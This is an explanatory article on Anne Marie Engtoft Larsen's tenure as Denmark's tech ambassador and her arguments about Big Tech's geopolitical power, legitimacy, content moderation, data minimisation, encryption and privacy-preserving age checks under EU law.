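# Anne Marie Engtoft Larsen on the Power and Accountability of Big Tech

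## Who is Anne Marie Engtoft Larsen, and what does a tech ambassador do?

Anne Marie Engtoft Larsen is a Danish business executive and former diplomat. From 2020 to 2026 she was Denmark's tech ambassador, representing the Danish state to the global technology industry much as other ambassadors represent it to foreign governments. In that post she argued that Big Tech, the few largest and mostly American technology companies, shapes societies as much as countries do, but that voters cannot remove these companies and elected governments must therefore set their limits. Since 2024 she has used the surname Engtoft Meldgaard, and most recent sources use that name.

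Denmark treats technology as a matter of foreign policy and sends diplomats to deal with companies as well as states. It calls this tech diplomacy, or TechPlomacy, and in 2017 became the first country to practise it. A tech ambassador cannot fine a company or order it to do anything, so Engtoft Larsen's achievements have to be judged against what the job involves.

### Her career

Engtoft Larsen came to the post from outside the foreign service. She studied international business and politics at Copenhagen Business School and international development at the London School of Economics. According to the World Economic Forum's *Anne Marie Engtoft Larsen*, a profile from before she became ambassador, she was elected vice president of the national students' union and to the boards of her business school and the Danish Consumer Council. She spent two years as a political and communication adviser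 to the Red-Green Alliance, a socialist party in the Danish parliament. She also co-founded Democratic Capital, a network that pressed for responsible and environmentally sustainable investment in customer-owned pension funds, insurers and energy companies.

That last project may be connected to her later views, but this is a weak inference from one line in a biography. A customer-owned pension fund has a lot of economic power, and its members can, at least on paper, choose who runs it. She later objected that Big Tech lacks any such check.

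From 2017 to 2020 she worked in Geneva for the World Economic Forum, the foundation that holds the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders. She led its work on the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", the Forum's name for the current wave of AI, biotechnology and connected machines, and on global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it pays for them. Her job was to recruit technology companies as partners, and she only later became known for wanting to limit them. *Meet the Ambassador*, her official biography from Denmark's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the work as bringing these companies together with governments and civil society to remove the barriers that keep new technology from scaling responsibly.

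Denmark appointed her in August 2020, when she was 33. The Copenhagen Post's *Denmark to get new tech ambassador* described her as the youngest ambassador in the country's history. Jeppe Kofod, then foreign minister, wanted Denmark to change the digital future "based on our values and principles, and not the other way around", and said this required a new strategy.

She changed her name midway through her term. In January 2024, a staff chart from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark (2024) still listed her as Engtoft Larsen. The ministry dated the office's new priorities May 2024, and Euronews Next called her Meldgaard in an interview within about a week after their release.

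She has since left the post. Computerworld's *Hun har en vigtig besked til alle danske CIO'er* (2026), an interview of 7 September 2026, reports that she was three weeks into a new job as chief commercial officer of Sparrow Quantum, after six years as ambassador. A mid-August start is consistent with the government's records. A chart of 5 August lists her as head of the foreign ministry's Techplomacy unit (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark, 2026), and the next chart, of 21 August, lists Louise Lund Henneberg as acting head (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark, 2026). Henneberg is a career diplomat who earlier led the ministry's International Quantum Hub, according to her conference biography, V2 Security's *Louise Lund Henneberg*.

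Some web pages still call Engtoft Larsen ambassador. The World Economic Forum's *Anne Marie Meldgaard* has her new title at the top and her old one in the text underneath. These biographies haven't been updated, so they are no reason to doubt the reports that carry a date. Her six years as ambassador may not have been unbroken. IDSF's undated *Speaker Profile*, from a security conference, presents Ditte Bjerregaard as acting tech ambassador after two years as deputy, without giving a reason. Bjerregaard probably stood in for her during an absence.

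Sparrow Quantum grew out of research at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen and works on quantum photonics, which uses light to carry information and may be a basis for future quantum computers. Computerworld's *Dansk kvante-virksomhed* (2026) reports that in her first weeks there, Engtoft Larsen called for more Danish and European investment in the field and pointed to the risk of foreign takeovers. Quantum technology was already among the ministry's priorities when she was ambassador, but she now speaks for a company that has an interest in that investment.

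### Why Denmark created the post

Denmark's plan to appoint a tech ambassador struck many people as a stunt. Vanian (2017) reported it in *Denmark to Appoint a ‘Silicon Valley Ambassador’*, under a headline that continued "As If Tech Was Its Own Country". Anders Samuelsen, then foreign minister, defended the plan partly by arguing that the American technology firms had amassed fortunes much larger than those of some countries with which Denmark keeps ordinary diplomatic relations (The Local, 2017). The ambassador was to open a broader dialogue with companies, research institutions, cities and other governments, so that Denmark would understand what was coming and could promote its interests and values.

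Others made a more commercial case. An early HuffPost article supporting the policy argued that Denmark could not work out its approach to technology alone, and that it had something to offer. The European Commission's index of digital economies had ranked Denmark first in 2016. The article also acknowledged that too many Danish firms had not gone digital, that the country was short of IT specialists, and that it ran a deficit in online trade. These are sensible reasons for wanting good contacts in California, but none of them requires an ambassador rather than a trade attaché.

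Casper Klynge, the career diplomat who became the first tech ambassador in 2017, gave a reason that bears on the title. In SBS's *Denmark ambassador for Silicon Valley* (2017), he argued that Silicon Valley's top firms have more influence on the world stage than many countries, and that diplomatic relations with them were therefore becoming more important. This doesn't necessarily follow, since governments have long taxed and regulated powerful companies without posting ambassadors to them. A critic could add that an embassy flatters a company by treating it like a state. But if Klynge is right about the firms' influence, a foreign ministry that ignores them will misunderstand part of its own subject.

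Klynge met with scepticism too, but by 2018 he was convinced that other countries must follow, according to The National's *How Casper Klynge is reinventing diplomacy as the world's first tech ambassador*. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark's *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy*, the office's account of itself, says that Denmark and Australia jointly lead a global network of cyber and tech ambassadors, and that more than 30 countries attend the network's annual retreat. This is good evidence that other governments saw the same need, but it doesn't show that the companies behave differently as a result.

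### The work of the office

The tech ambassador has a global mandate to follow the technology industry, while an ordinary ambassador is accredited to one country or a few. The office has locations in Silicon Valley and Copenhagen. An older staff page, the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador's *Team*, also lists Beijing, but the ministry now counts only two offices. From early on, embassies elsewhere were also meant to send home information about technology to inform policy.

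The ambassador first lived in Silicon Valley. The Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador later moved the post to Copenhagen, effective 1 August, but kept a team in California. In *Denmark Seeks to Strengthen European Tech Diplomacy and Global Engagement*, the office wrote that recent advances in AI showed Silicon Valley was still an epicentre of technology, but that Denmark wanted to do more of its tech diplomacy in Europe and with the wider world.

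The ministry divides the work into two parts. In the first, officials do what any embassy does and raise the Danish government's concerns, in this case with technology companies. A Danish authority that has a problem with a platform can then reach the people who run it, instead of a sales office in Copenhagen. In the second, the office deals with governments, trying to shape international rules on technology through the EU, NATO and the UN, and through agreements with individual countries.

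The Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador was recruiting for its Palo Alto premises in August and September 2026, and its job notice, *Tech Advisor for the Office of Denmark’s Tech Ambassador in Silicon Valley*, describes the daily work. The adviser covers online platforms and "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. The duties include writing analyses and diplomatic cables, following American and European regulation, keeping up contacts in the companies and helping to look after visiting ministers. Much of the portfolio concerns Europe's dependence on foreign technology. Apart from the subject matter, the duties are those of a political officer in any embassy, and they don't include enforcement.

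The office does employ people who know the technology. Its chief AI adviser, Nikolaj Munch Andersen, has a degree in cognitive science and has co-written research papers on language technology, according to Techritory's *Nikolaj Munch Andersen*. But the ministry now groups the office with security rather than trade, whatever commercial hopes there were when the post was created. On both charts from August 2026, the Techplomacy unit comes under the state secretary for foreign policy, next to the units for security policy and economic security, while export promotion and inward investment come under a different state secretary.

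### Two strategies

Engtoft Larsen worked under two written strategies. The first dates from 2021, after Kofod called for a new strategy, and had three themes: responsibility, democracy and security. Under responsibility, the government asked companies to accept a societal responsibility, meaning duties to society beyond obeying the law.

The second is *A Responsible Technological Future for Denmark and the World*, which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark published in May 2024. The first of its four strategic priorities is AI and quantum technology. It treats setting rules for technology as a political responsibility that companies cannot fulfil on society's behalf, and it presents Denmark's own contribution as largely helping to make EU law.

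Both documents set out a ministry's policy. They bind Danish diplomats in what they say and work for, but they do not bind companies, whose obligations come from other sources.

### The European laws behind the talk

Four EU laws come up constantly in this field.

The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, has governed the use of personal data since 2018. An organisation needs a legal basis for collecting data and may collect only what its purpose requires, a principle called data minimisation. People can ask to see the data an organisation holds on them and, in many cases, have it erased.

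The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with what users post. Platforms must give people a way to report illegal content and must explain why they remove content. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services pose to society, for example to elections or children, and act to reduce them.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) deals with market power. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies so large that other businesses can hardly reach customers without them, and it forbids certain conduct outright. For instance, a gatekeeper may not rank its own products above its rivals' in its search results.

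The AI Act of 2024 sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as some forms of social scoring, and sets strict requirements for others, such as software that screens job applicants. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots.

Fines under all four rise with a company's worldwide turnover, up to 4% for the gravest breaches of the GDPR, 6% under the DSA and 10% for a first offence under the DMA. A small country could write such percentages into its own law but would have trouble making them effective. Denmark has about six million inhabitants, and a company that disliked a Danish rule could comply with it only there or withdraw the service. The EU has around 450 million, which few companies would give up. The EU is also a single market, and 27 different rulebooks for the same app would break it up, so the member states have agreed to make these rules together,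 which leaves each little legal room to add its own version.

Denmark takes part in this through its ministers, who vote in the Council of the EU, and through the Danish members of the European Parliament. Its role in enforcement is more limited. The European Commission enforces the DMA and the strictest duties in the DSA. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base takes the lead, and for many of the American giants that country is Ireland. A Danish tech ambassador therefore argues to companies for rules that others adopt and enforce.

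### Speaking for a government

An ambassador states the policy of a government, so it is hard to tell which of Engtoft Larsen's public views are her own. Samuelsen and Klynge both compared companies to countries in 2017, three years before she took office, and the ministry still writes that the most influential companies hold power "that rivals nation states". Its current page also uses Kofod's phrasing from 2020, that technology "must serve society, not the other way around". Engtoft Larsen may have believed this when she said something similar as ambassador, but saying it was also part of her job.

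Engtoft Larsen's own views can be partly separated from Danish policy. Samuelsen, Kofod and Lars Løkke Rasmussen, the foreign minister when she left, come from three different parties, none of them the one she used to advise. A claim made under all three ministers is most safely read as Danish policy. There is more reason to take a view as hers if she spoke for herself in an interview, or if the theme goes back to her years in Geneva. For example, she told Euronews Next that technology should help to mend the growing divide between the Global North and South, and should not hold anyone down. That is close to what she had worked on at the World Economic Forum, before she answered to a minister.

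## Why does she treat tech companies as geopolitical actors?

A geopolitical actor is a body whose decisions alter relations between states or a state's security. Engtoft Larsen counts the largest technology companies among them. She told Euronews Next in 2024 that they "have influence over geopolitics", and that Denmark engaged with them partly to keep the Western tech industry "on the right side of history". She explained her reasoning more fully in *A Conversation with Denmark's Tech Ambassador* (Hendrix, 2023), an interview with the researcher Courtney Radsch.

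### From daily life to foreign policy

She starts with people's everyday use of technology. She told Radsch that tech companies are with her from the moment she wakes until she goes to bed. She said she relies on them for work, social life, entertainment and news, and that they would choose her matches on Tinder if she weren't married. She had said almost the same thing in a December 2022 interview for the Bertelsmann Foundation's *Democracy Needs Tech Support*. Engtoft Larsen (2021) made a similar point in *Fælles om den digitale fremtid* ("Together on the digital future"), an essay for the Danish foreign-policy journal *Udenrigs*, where she wrote that for many Danes an iPhone is the last thing they see at night and the first they look at in the morning.

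This shows that the products are everywhere, but that alone doesn't give the companies power. Danes also use electricity all day, and few of them worry about the grid operator's political influence. Platforms differ because they can change what people see and whom they reach. In an essay on the tech giants and Danish democracy, the Danish scholar Johan Farkas writes that foreign companies now mediate much of Danes' social contact, debate and news. He defines the power they gain from this as an ability to widen, limit and influence how Danes enter into social and political relations and find new knowledge. Engtoft Larsen expresses a similar worry about politics in her essay, where she thinks opaque algorithms amplify misinformation and conspiracy theories even in stable democracies.

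In the 2023 interview, Engtoft Larsen compared tech companies to the foreign countries that matter to Denmark. She said Denmark has always sent diplomats where it had something at stake, whether a war, an export market or a cultural tie, and that some companies now have more influence over Danish society than traditional countries do. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, makes a bolder argument in her book *The Tech Coup*. According to GZERO's *Is Silicon Valley eroding democracy?*, Schaake thinks the largest American companies have gradually displaced democratic governments as the most powerful forces in people's lives. Engtoft Larsen's claim is much easier to believe, since Microsoft could plausibly matter more to daily life in Denmark than most of the states with which Denmark exchanges ambassadors, without having displaced the Danish government in anything.

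The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark most clearly connects tech companies' influence on citizens to their influence on states in its 2024 strategy. The ministry writes that companies' decisions about where to make their products, how much to invest in new technology, what values underlie their policies, and where to offer their services "have geopolitical implications". This list would fit an oil company or a shipping line nearly as well. If anything sets tech companies apart, it is that they combine this economic weight with control over how people communicate.

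Engtoft Larsen thinks diplomacy has entered a new phase, which she explains with a short history. In *Updating diplomacy*, a Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs post on her office's website, she describes three waves. In the first, which began at Vienna in 1815, states sent diplomats to one another. In the second, after the Second World War, governments posted large numbers of diplomats to New York and Geneva to work with international organisations. In the third, now under way, governments also deal with what she calls "corporate non-state actors". The post is undated, but she mentions the new EU-US Trade and Technology Council and the ongoing debate on the DSA and the DMA, so she probably wrote it in the second half of 2021.

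The scheme is rough as history. Italian city-states kept resident ambassadors in the fifteenth century, and the diplomats at the Congress of Vienna mainly settled how to rank them. Powerful companies are not new to diplomacy either. The East India Company kept an army, ruled much of India and made treaties with Indian princes until the British Parliament ended its rule in 1858. The scheme is more useful for showing how the third wave differs from the second. States created the United Nations by treaty and sit in its assembly, so a diplomat in New York is still dealing indirectly with governments, whereas Meta is a company that governments neither created nor run.

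### Who should set the limits

After comparing the companies with countries, she immediately told Radsch that they lack a country's legitimacy because "you can't elect them or un-elect them". She is right that they lack democratic legitimacy, which is the right to rule that comes from being chosen, and removable, by the people ruled. In her 2021 essay, she concludes from this that elected governments and the people they represent should set the framework for politics and public debate, rather than private companies' guidelines.

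People can choose whether to use these companies' products, and shareholders can vote, but neither resembles an election among the people whom the companies' rules affect. Someone who leaves a social network leaves behind the friends who stay, and a school or hospital can't easily change its software. Shareholders' votes depend on the shares they hold, and at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes.

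A harder objection is that Danes can't vote out the governments of France or China either, yet Denmark keeps embassies in both countries. The lack of a Danish vote therefore can't be the whole complaint. French voters can remove their government, but Chinese citizens can't, and Denmark recognises China's government because it governs a territory, however its leaders came to power. Engtoft Larsen's point about legitimacy therefore works as an argument about who may make rules for Danes. It does little to settle whom Danish diplomats should talk to, and for that she relies only on the companies' influence.

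She also appeals to public opinion. Her essay cites a 2020 survey, conducted by the consultancy Analyse & Tal for the foreign ministry, in which only 3% of Danes thought companies themselves should set the guidelines for new technology. A poll can't establish who has a right to rule, but this one makes it hard to argue that Danes have quietly agreed to let companies decide. Later in the essay she reports that most Danes want *international organisations* to set the guidelines, and she takes this as a reason for the EU to have a strong voice. That isn't quite the same as wanting elected governments to do it, so the survey supports her less firmly on who should decide than on who shouldn't. Voters can't directly remove the leadership of an international organisation, and even in the EU they act through national governments and a parliament they share with 26 other countries.

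She argues for diplomacy because law is slow. In 2023 she said that governments had left the industry unregulated for decades and would not have perfect regulation tomorrow. Until they do, she thinks diplomats should tell companies what Denmark expects of them beyond the law. She made a similar point to the Bertelsmann Foundation, saying that governments could not yet protect democracy online through regulation alone.

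### Australia and Ukraine

Two cases show what a company can do to a state. Engtoft Larsen raised the first herself when Radsch asked whether platforms should decide which news outlets may appear on them. She recalled that Meta had briefly cut off most of the Australian media in a dispute over who should pay for journalism.

In February 2021 the Australian parliament was about to pass the News Media Bargaining Code. It would let the government make large platforms negotiate payments to publishers, with an arbitrator choosing between the two sides' offers if they could not agree. On 18 February Facebook responded by blocking Australians from reading or sharing news links from any country on its service. The block also affected the pages of health departments, emergency services and charities, a few days before the country began vaccinating against Covid-19. Facebook said blocking those pages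 was a mistake and restored them.

After five days, the government offered amendments and Facebook agreed to bring news back. One amendment required the treasurer to consider the deals a platform had already made with publishers before applying the code to it. Parliament passed the law that week. Facebook and Google then signed deals with many publishers and so avoided the compulsory part of the code. In 2024, Meta announced that it would not renew its deals.

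A company won changes to an elected government's bill by withdrawing a service, which is good evidence for her worry about legitimacy. It is weaker evidence that tech companies are geopolitical actors, because the quarrel was between one company and one government over a domestic law. She also took the episode to show how much the platforms depend on independent media. But in August 2023, four months after the interview, Meta removed news in Canada over a similar law and had not restored it two years later, so it can evidently do without news, at least in a market of that size.

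The second case fits the definition of a geopolitical actor much better. In its 2024 strategy, Denmark's Ministry of Foreign Affairs mentions a private business owner deciding whether Ukraine's military will have internet access at the front. It doesn't name the owner, but the description fits Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Starlink satellite network. At the Ukrainian government's request, SpaceX activated Starlink in Ukraine within days of the Russian invasion in February 2022, and Ukraine's army came to depend on it.

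In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet in Crimea, where Starlink did not work. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to cut the coverage, then corrected this to say that coverage was already off and Musk had refused an urgent request to turn it on. Musk said agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. The ministry's wording fits the corrected version. Musk, a private citizen, decided what a state at war could do with its weapons, and weighed the risk of escalation as a head of government might.

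Governments still constrained Musk, however. He later said that American sanctions prevented SpaceX from offering the service in Crimea without official approval, and that he would have turned it on if the president had told him to. In June 2023 the Pentagon announced a contract with SpaceX for Starlink in Ukraine, which gave the company obligations to a paying government and so removed some of his discretion. In its strategy, the ministry writes that the industry has helped to defend Ukraine, but that there is no guarantee large companies will go on helping when new tensions arise.

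### Are the companies really as powerful as countries?

People who compare companies with countries often use money as the measure. When Denmark announced its first tech ambassador, Reuters' *Why Silicon Valley Carries More Weight on the Global Stage* (2017) compared Facebook's market value of $437 billion with Denmark's 2016 gross domestic product (GDP) of $310 billion. The gap has since grown much larger. The ministry's 2024 strategy includes a ranking of tech companies by market value at the end of February that year, with Microsoft first at $3,037 billion. Danish GDP in 2023 was a little over $400 billion, so by this measure Microsoft looks more than seven times as big as Denmark.

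A company's market value and a country's GDP measure different things. Market value is the price of all a company's shares on a given day, and reflects what investors expect the company to earn over its whole future. GDP is the value of what a country produces in a single year, so dividing one by the other is like comparing the price of a house with somebody's annual salary.

Revenue is more comparable to GDP than market value is, since it also covers a year. Microsoft's was about $245 billion in the year to June 2024. But revenue still overstates the company's size, because GDP counts only value added. A baker who buys flour for 40 kroner and sells the bread for 100 has revenue of 100 and adds 60. Microsoft's value added likewise excludes what it buys from other firms, such as electricity and computer chips, so it is below $245 billion, or at most about three-fifths of Danish GDP. The correction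 is larger for Facebook, whose 2016 revenue was about $28 billion, less than a tenth of the Danish GDP that its market value exceeded.

The Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk is a good example of how poorly market value measures power. In 2023 its market value exceeded Denmark's GDP, but Danish authorities went on taxing and inspecting it as before. The Danish state did not become any stronger when the company lost more than half its value between mid-2024 and late 2025.

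The ministry's ranking compares companies only with one another. Engtoft Larsen instead cites user bases "far larger than the population of many countries" in her post, which is a better measure of reach. But users are not a population in the political sense, because one person can use five platforms at once and owes none of them taxes or military service.

The companies lack sovereignty, the final authority to make and enforce law in a territory. They have no territory, courts or armies. A state can license, fine or ban them, and sometimes does. Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X, Musk's social network, in August 2024 for defying its orders. Within six weeks X had complied, paid its fines and returned. Australia got less from Facebook, so the power to ban is evidently more useful to some governments than to others. But even there, Facebook could refuse to serve the country but could not stop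 parliament from legislating.

A ruling from September 2026, after Engtoft Larsen had left office, makes the difference plainer, though it is not her example. Anthropic, the American company behind the AI model Claude, had asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026), and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a California court had ruled that a parallel designation under another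 law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

The government itself argued that a private company could affect national security, which is what Engtoft Larsen means by a geopolitical actor. Yet Anthropic could only challenge the designation by suing in the courts of the state that had imposed it. The dispute fits her argument about legitimacy less well, because the company wanted limits on surveillance and the elected government did not, and she has repeatedly warned about governments using technology to watch their citizens. An elected government has a better claim than a company to set the rules, but it may still set bad ones, so people also need courts and rights to protect them from it. Danes also had no vote over either the company or the government.

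### Does an ambassador give companies a standing they lack?

Sending an ambassador to tech companies seems an odd way to make the point that they have no democratic legitimacy. VentureBeat's *Tech giants small countries and the future of techplomacy* (2019) described her predecessor's job as treating these businesses as if they were superpowers. *Denmark's 'techplomacy' efforts should confront inequalities*, from the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS), was sharper, saying the original policy treated the tech giants as "quasi-states", which is DIIS's phrase and not hers. It added that the companies turned out not to want diplomatic relations, which suggests that they did not much value the standing on offer.

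She argues that sending an ambassador to a company only acknowledges its influence. In the 2023 interview she described her role as a link between industry and policymakers, and said that it was still up to governments and the people they represent to "set the guard rails". She argued that there is nothing extraordinary about regulating tech, since Europe regulates every other industry. The law supports her position. Only states exchange diplomatic missions under the Vienna Convention of 1961, and a company gains no immunity or treaty rights from the visit of a Danish official with the title of ambassador.

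Whether the ambassador treats tech companies as equals also depends on what she discusses with them. Jovan Kurbalija, a former diplomat who directs the non-profit DiploFoundation, told Euronews Next that Denmark cannot negotiate AI rules with the companies because that is the EU's responsibility. He meant this as a limit on what Danish tech diplomacy can achieve, but it also helps her case. She would be treating a company as an equal if she bargained with it over the content of a law, but not if she explained the law and asked the company to do more than it requires.

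Denmark has not always kept to that line in practice. By the end of 2022 the Copenhagen Pledge, a Danish-led commitment to make technology work for democracy, had 150 signatories, and Engtoft Larsen told the Bertelsmann Foundation with some pride that they included the largest tech companies as well as countries from Ghana to the United States. In its 2024 strategy, the ministry seeks to "govern together" with civil society, governments and industry on rules for the internet.

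The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came after her time and is not her example, shows the risk in this. Six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November 2026, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the United States or China. Companies and states have the same role in a pledge like this, since each can choose whether to sign, but Google and Meta must comply with the AI Act if they want to do business in Europe. Her distinction between hearing companies and letting them decide therefore holds well for legislation, where they may lobby but have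 no vote. It is much weaker for a pledge, because each company that signs has also decided how much to promise.

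## What does she ask of companies on content, data and AI?

Engtoft Larsen made most of her demands in the interview with Courtney Radsch that Hendrix published in April 2023. Many of them arise because companies earn little from six million Danes and almost nothing from Greenlanders, and so have no strong commercial reason to serve either well. She therefore appeals to companies' societal responsibility. EU law now covers some of what she asked for, so on those points Denmark no longer depends on companies' goodwill.

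### Small languages

She told Radsch that platforms had many English-speaking moderators ahead of the American elections, but very few for languages that hardly anyone on the US West Coast speaks. Moderators decide whether to remove, label or limit what users post. Those who don't know Danish can't reliably tell a Danish threat from a joke, and she argued that democracy in Denmark depends on having moderators who know the language.

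The DSA doesn't require platforms to employ Danish speakers, but the largest ones must report every six months how many moderators they have for each official EU language. X's first report, in autumn 2023, listed moderators for 11 of the 24 languages, but none for Danish. By the following spring, X had cut its moderation staff by almost a fifth and covered only seven languages, and the European Commission demanded details. Meta and TikTok both listed Danish-speaking moderators in 2023, so the Danish market evidently wasn't too small for every company. The companies initially counted moderators differently, but the Commission has since prescribed a common format, starting with the reports due in early 2026.

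The number of human moderators matters less as software does more of the moderating. A platform could reply that its language model reads Danish well enough, and she gave that reply some support when she said that advances in language technology make it possible to include many more languages. The DSA also requires platforms to publish error rates for automated moderation in each language. Those rates would be a better test of her complaint than the number of Danes a platform employs.

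None of this helps with Greenlandic. Greenland belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark but not to the EU, so the DSA doesn't apply there, and no platform has to count its Greenlandic-speaking moderators. Engtoft Larsen said her office had made it a high priority to work with the big platforms on the language, and that some still had no app store in Greenlandic. She put Greenland's population at 30,000 to 40,000. It is nearer 57,000, but that is still too few people to affect any large company's revenue, so Denmark has to rely almost entirely on persuasion. The Danish agency for digital government, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, has done what she asks of others by offering its identity app, AltID, in Greenlandic and Faroese as well as Danish and English.

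She also hoped that generative AI could produce text in languages that have little of it. But a model trained on little Greenlandic writes it badly, and later models may learn from the bad text. In 2025 Kenneth Wehr, who had run the Greenlandic Wikipedia almost alone, asked for its closure because people who didn't speak the language had filled it with machine translations.

### News outlets and payment for journalism

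She said flatly that platforms should not decide which news outlets may appear on them, and cited Meta's removal of Australian news as a warning. Since August 2025, the European Media Freedom Act has partly limited this power. Before a very large platform suspends a recognised outlet's content for breaking the platform's terms, it must give its reasons and normally allow 24 hours for a reply, though the decision is still the platform's. The act also doesn't require platforms to carry news, so it would probably not have stopped Meta in Australia.

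In its 2024 strategy, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark also asks companies to take responsibility for countering disinformation. That would be hard to combine with a complete ban on platform vetoes, because some disinformation comes from sites that call themselves news outlets, and a platform can't act against those sites without judging whether they really are news outlets.

She said the money platforms pay publishers in Europe "covers maybe one journalist per news outlet per year". She gave no source, and an average would hide the difference between a national daily and a local weekly. But there is good reason to expect small sums. The payments rest on a 2019 EU copyright directive, which gives publishers a right over the online reuse of their articles for two years but exempts links and very short extracts. A search engine can do a lot with these, so publishers are bargaining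 over something it may not need.

She wanted platforms and the press to stop treating payment as a contest over shares and look for a common interest in reliable information, but she didn't name a fairer sum or a formula. This is one of her weakest demands, because a company can agree to it without paying anyone. She was more candid about the public's part in the problem, saying that most people would rather watch "stupid TikTok videos" than read a well-researched article, a preference no payment scheme will change.

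### Less data, and encryption

Radsch suggested that Europe's dispute with Silicon Valley over privacy was really about business models. Engtoft Larsen replied that a video service or a shop doesn't need to know her politics, sexual preferences or secrets to be useful to her. She asked companies to build AI that needs less personal information, and pointed to Apple as a firm that had chosen privacy and done well with customers.

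Apple is a convenient example because it earns most of its money by selling devices, while Meta earns nearly all of its money from advertising targeted with personal data. Apple's success therefore doesn't show that Meta could afford to do the same.

The law has been more useful to her here than Apple's example. The GDPR's principle of data minimisation already limits services to the data they need. Its weakness was always that a company selling targeted advertising could claim to need nearly everything, and it was unclear who should decide. In October 2024, in a case brought against Meta by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a social network may not use all the personal data it holds for advertising without limits on time or type of data. The DSA also forbids platforms to target advertising at minors by profiling them.

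She also wants platforms to keep end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the sender and recipient can read it. Even with a warrant, police can't get a readable copy from the service that carries it. Critics say this protects criminals. She answered that people wrongly treat privacy and security as incompatible. She sees them as a continuum and wants to address security threats without compromising individual privacy.

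Her own government tested this in 2025, when Denmark held the presidency of the Council of the EU. The Danish justice minister, Peter Hummelgaard, proposed that authorities could order messaging services, including encrypted ones, to scan for images of child abuse. The user's phone would check an image before encrypting it. This would leave the encryption intact but let a third party have private messages inspected, which is what people use encryption to prevent. Hummelgaard dropped compulsory scanning in October after Germany refused to support it, and in November the member states agreed on a position that left scanning voluntary.

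The continuum is little help with a choice like this. Governments can compromise on how long to keep data or who may see it, but a phone either inspects messages before sending them or doesn't. Engtoft Larsen's general principle favours not inspecting them. But an ambassador could hardly campaign against a justice minister's proposal, so any silence on her part wouldn't show what she thinks of it.

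### Age checks that reveal only an age limit

Engtoft Larsen wanted a digital identity that would show a service only whether she is over 18, not even her gender or location. She linked this to "middleware", a term she took from the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. He uses it mainly for independent software that sits between a platform and its users and lets them choose how to filter what they see. She was stretching the term, although an age check of this kind also sits between a platform and its users. Denmark now has one, called AltID. Biometric Update's *Denmark launches AltID digital wallet for proof of age, identity* reports that the app is voluntary and works in shops and bars as well as online.

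Digitaliseringsstyrelsen explains the design in a guide from May 2026. A user aged 13 or over logs in with MitID, the national electronic ID, and receives an age proof, which is stored on their phone. The proof has a true-or-false value for each of nine ages between 13 and 67. For an 18-year-old, the values for 13, 15, 16 and 18 are true and those from 21 up are false. The proof contains no name, birth date or identity number.

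When a social network needs to check a user's age, it shows a code or a button that opens the app. The app shows the user which value the network has requested, and the user swipes to send it. The network can verify from the proof itself that it is genuine and unaltered and that it hasn't moved to another phone.

The designers also had to stop two less obvious leaks:

- **The state could learn which sites people visit.** Because the proof is on the phone, the network can check it without contacting the agency. To find out whether the agency has cancelled a proof, the network downloads a list of zeros and ones covering tens of thousands of proofs and looks up one position, so nobody else can see which proof it was checking.
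- **The network could recognise a returning visitor.** Every proof carries some technical data unique to it. The app therefore receives 30 proofs at a time, uses each only once and fetches more when they run out.

This is very close to what she described, but it has limits. A discreet age check doesn't reduce what a network can collect about a user whose name and photographs it already has. The proof also gives the age of the phone's registered owner, who may be the older sister of the child using it. And AltID contains an identity card with a name, address and national identity number, which a company might prefer to ask for. The agency has made that harder by requiring companies to register before they can request anything beyond an age proof online.

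Caroline Stage, then Denmark's digital minister, told Fortune (2025) that the government could force the tech giants to check ages properly, but not to use its app, AltID. A platform might scan faces or passports instead, and learn far more than Engtoft Larsen thinks it should. Denmark tried to prevent this at EU level. According to the Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs' *European ministers support Danish declaration on better protection of children online*, the ministers called for a European legal requirement that age checks on social media be effective and "privacy-safe". The Commission has its own open-source app, which von der Leyen, in *Keynote address by President von der Leyen at the European Summit*, credited with the highest privacy standards in the world.

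An age limit can be unlawful if its age checks don't protect privacy. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, reports that France's Constitutional Council struck down a ban on social media for under-15s. The council found that the ban disproportionately limited free expression and, separately, that parliament had not provided the privacy safeguards that age checks require.

Governments now want these checks mainly to keep children off social media, which goes further than she asked. In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act. Smalley (2026), in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*, reports that the act would set a minimum age of 15 for opening an account. Children between 13 and 15 could use only restricted "mini accounts" under a parent's account, for up to an hour a day. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media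 for under-13s*, adds that the act would switch off AI chatbots for minors and allow fines of up to 6%. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree to it.

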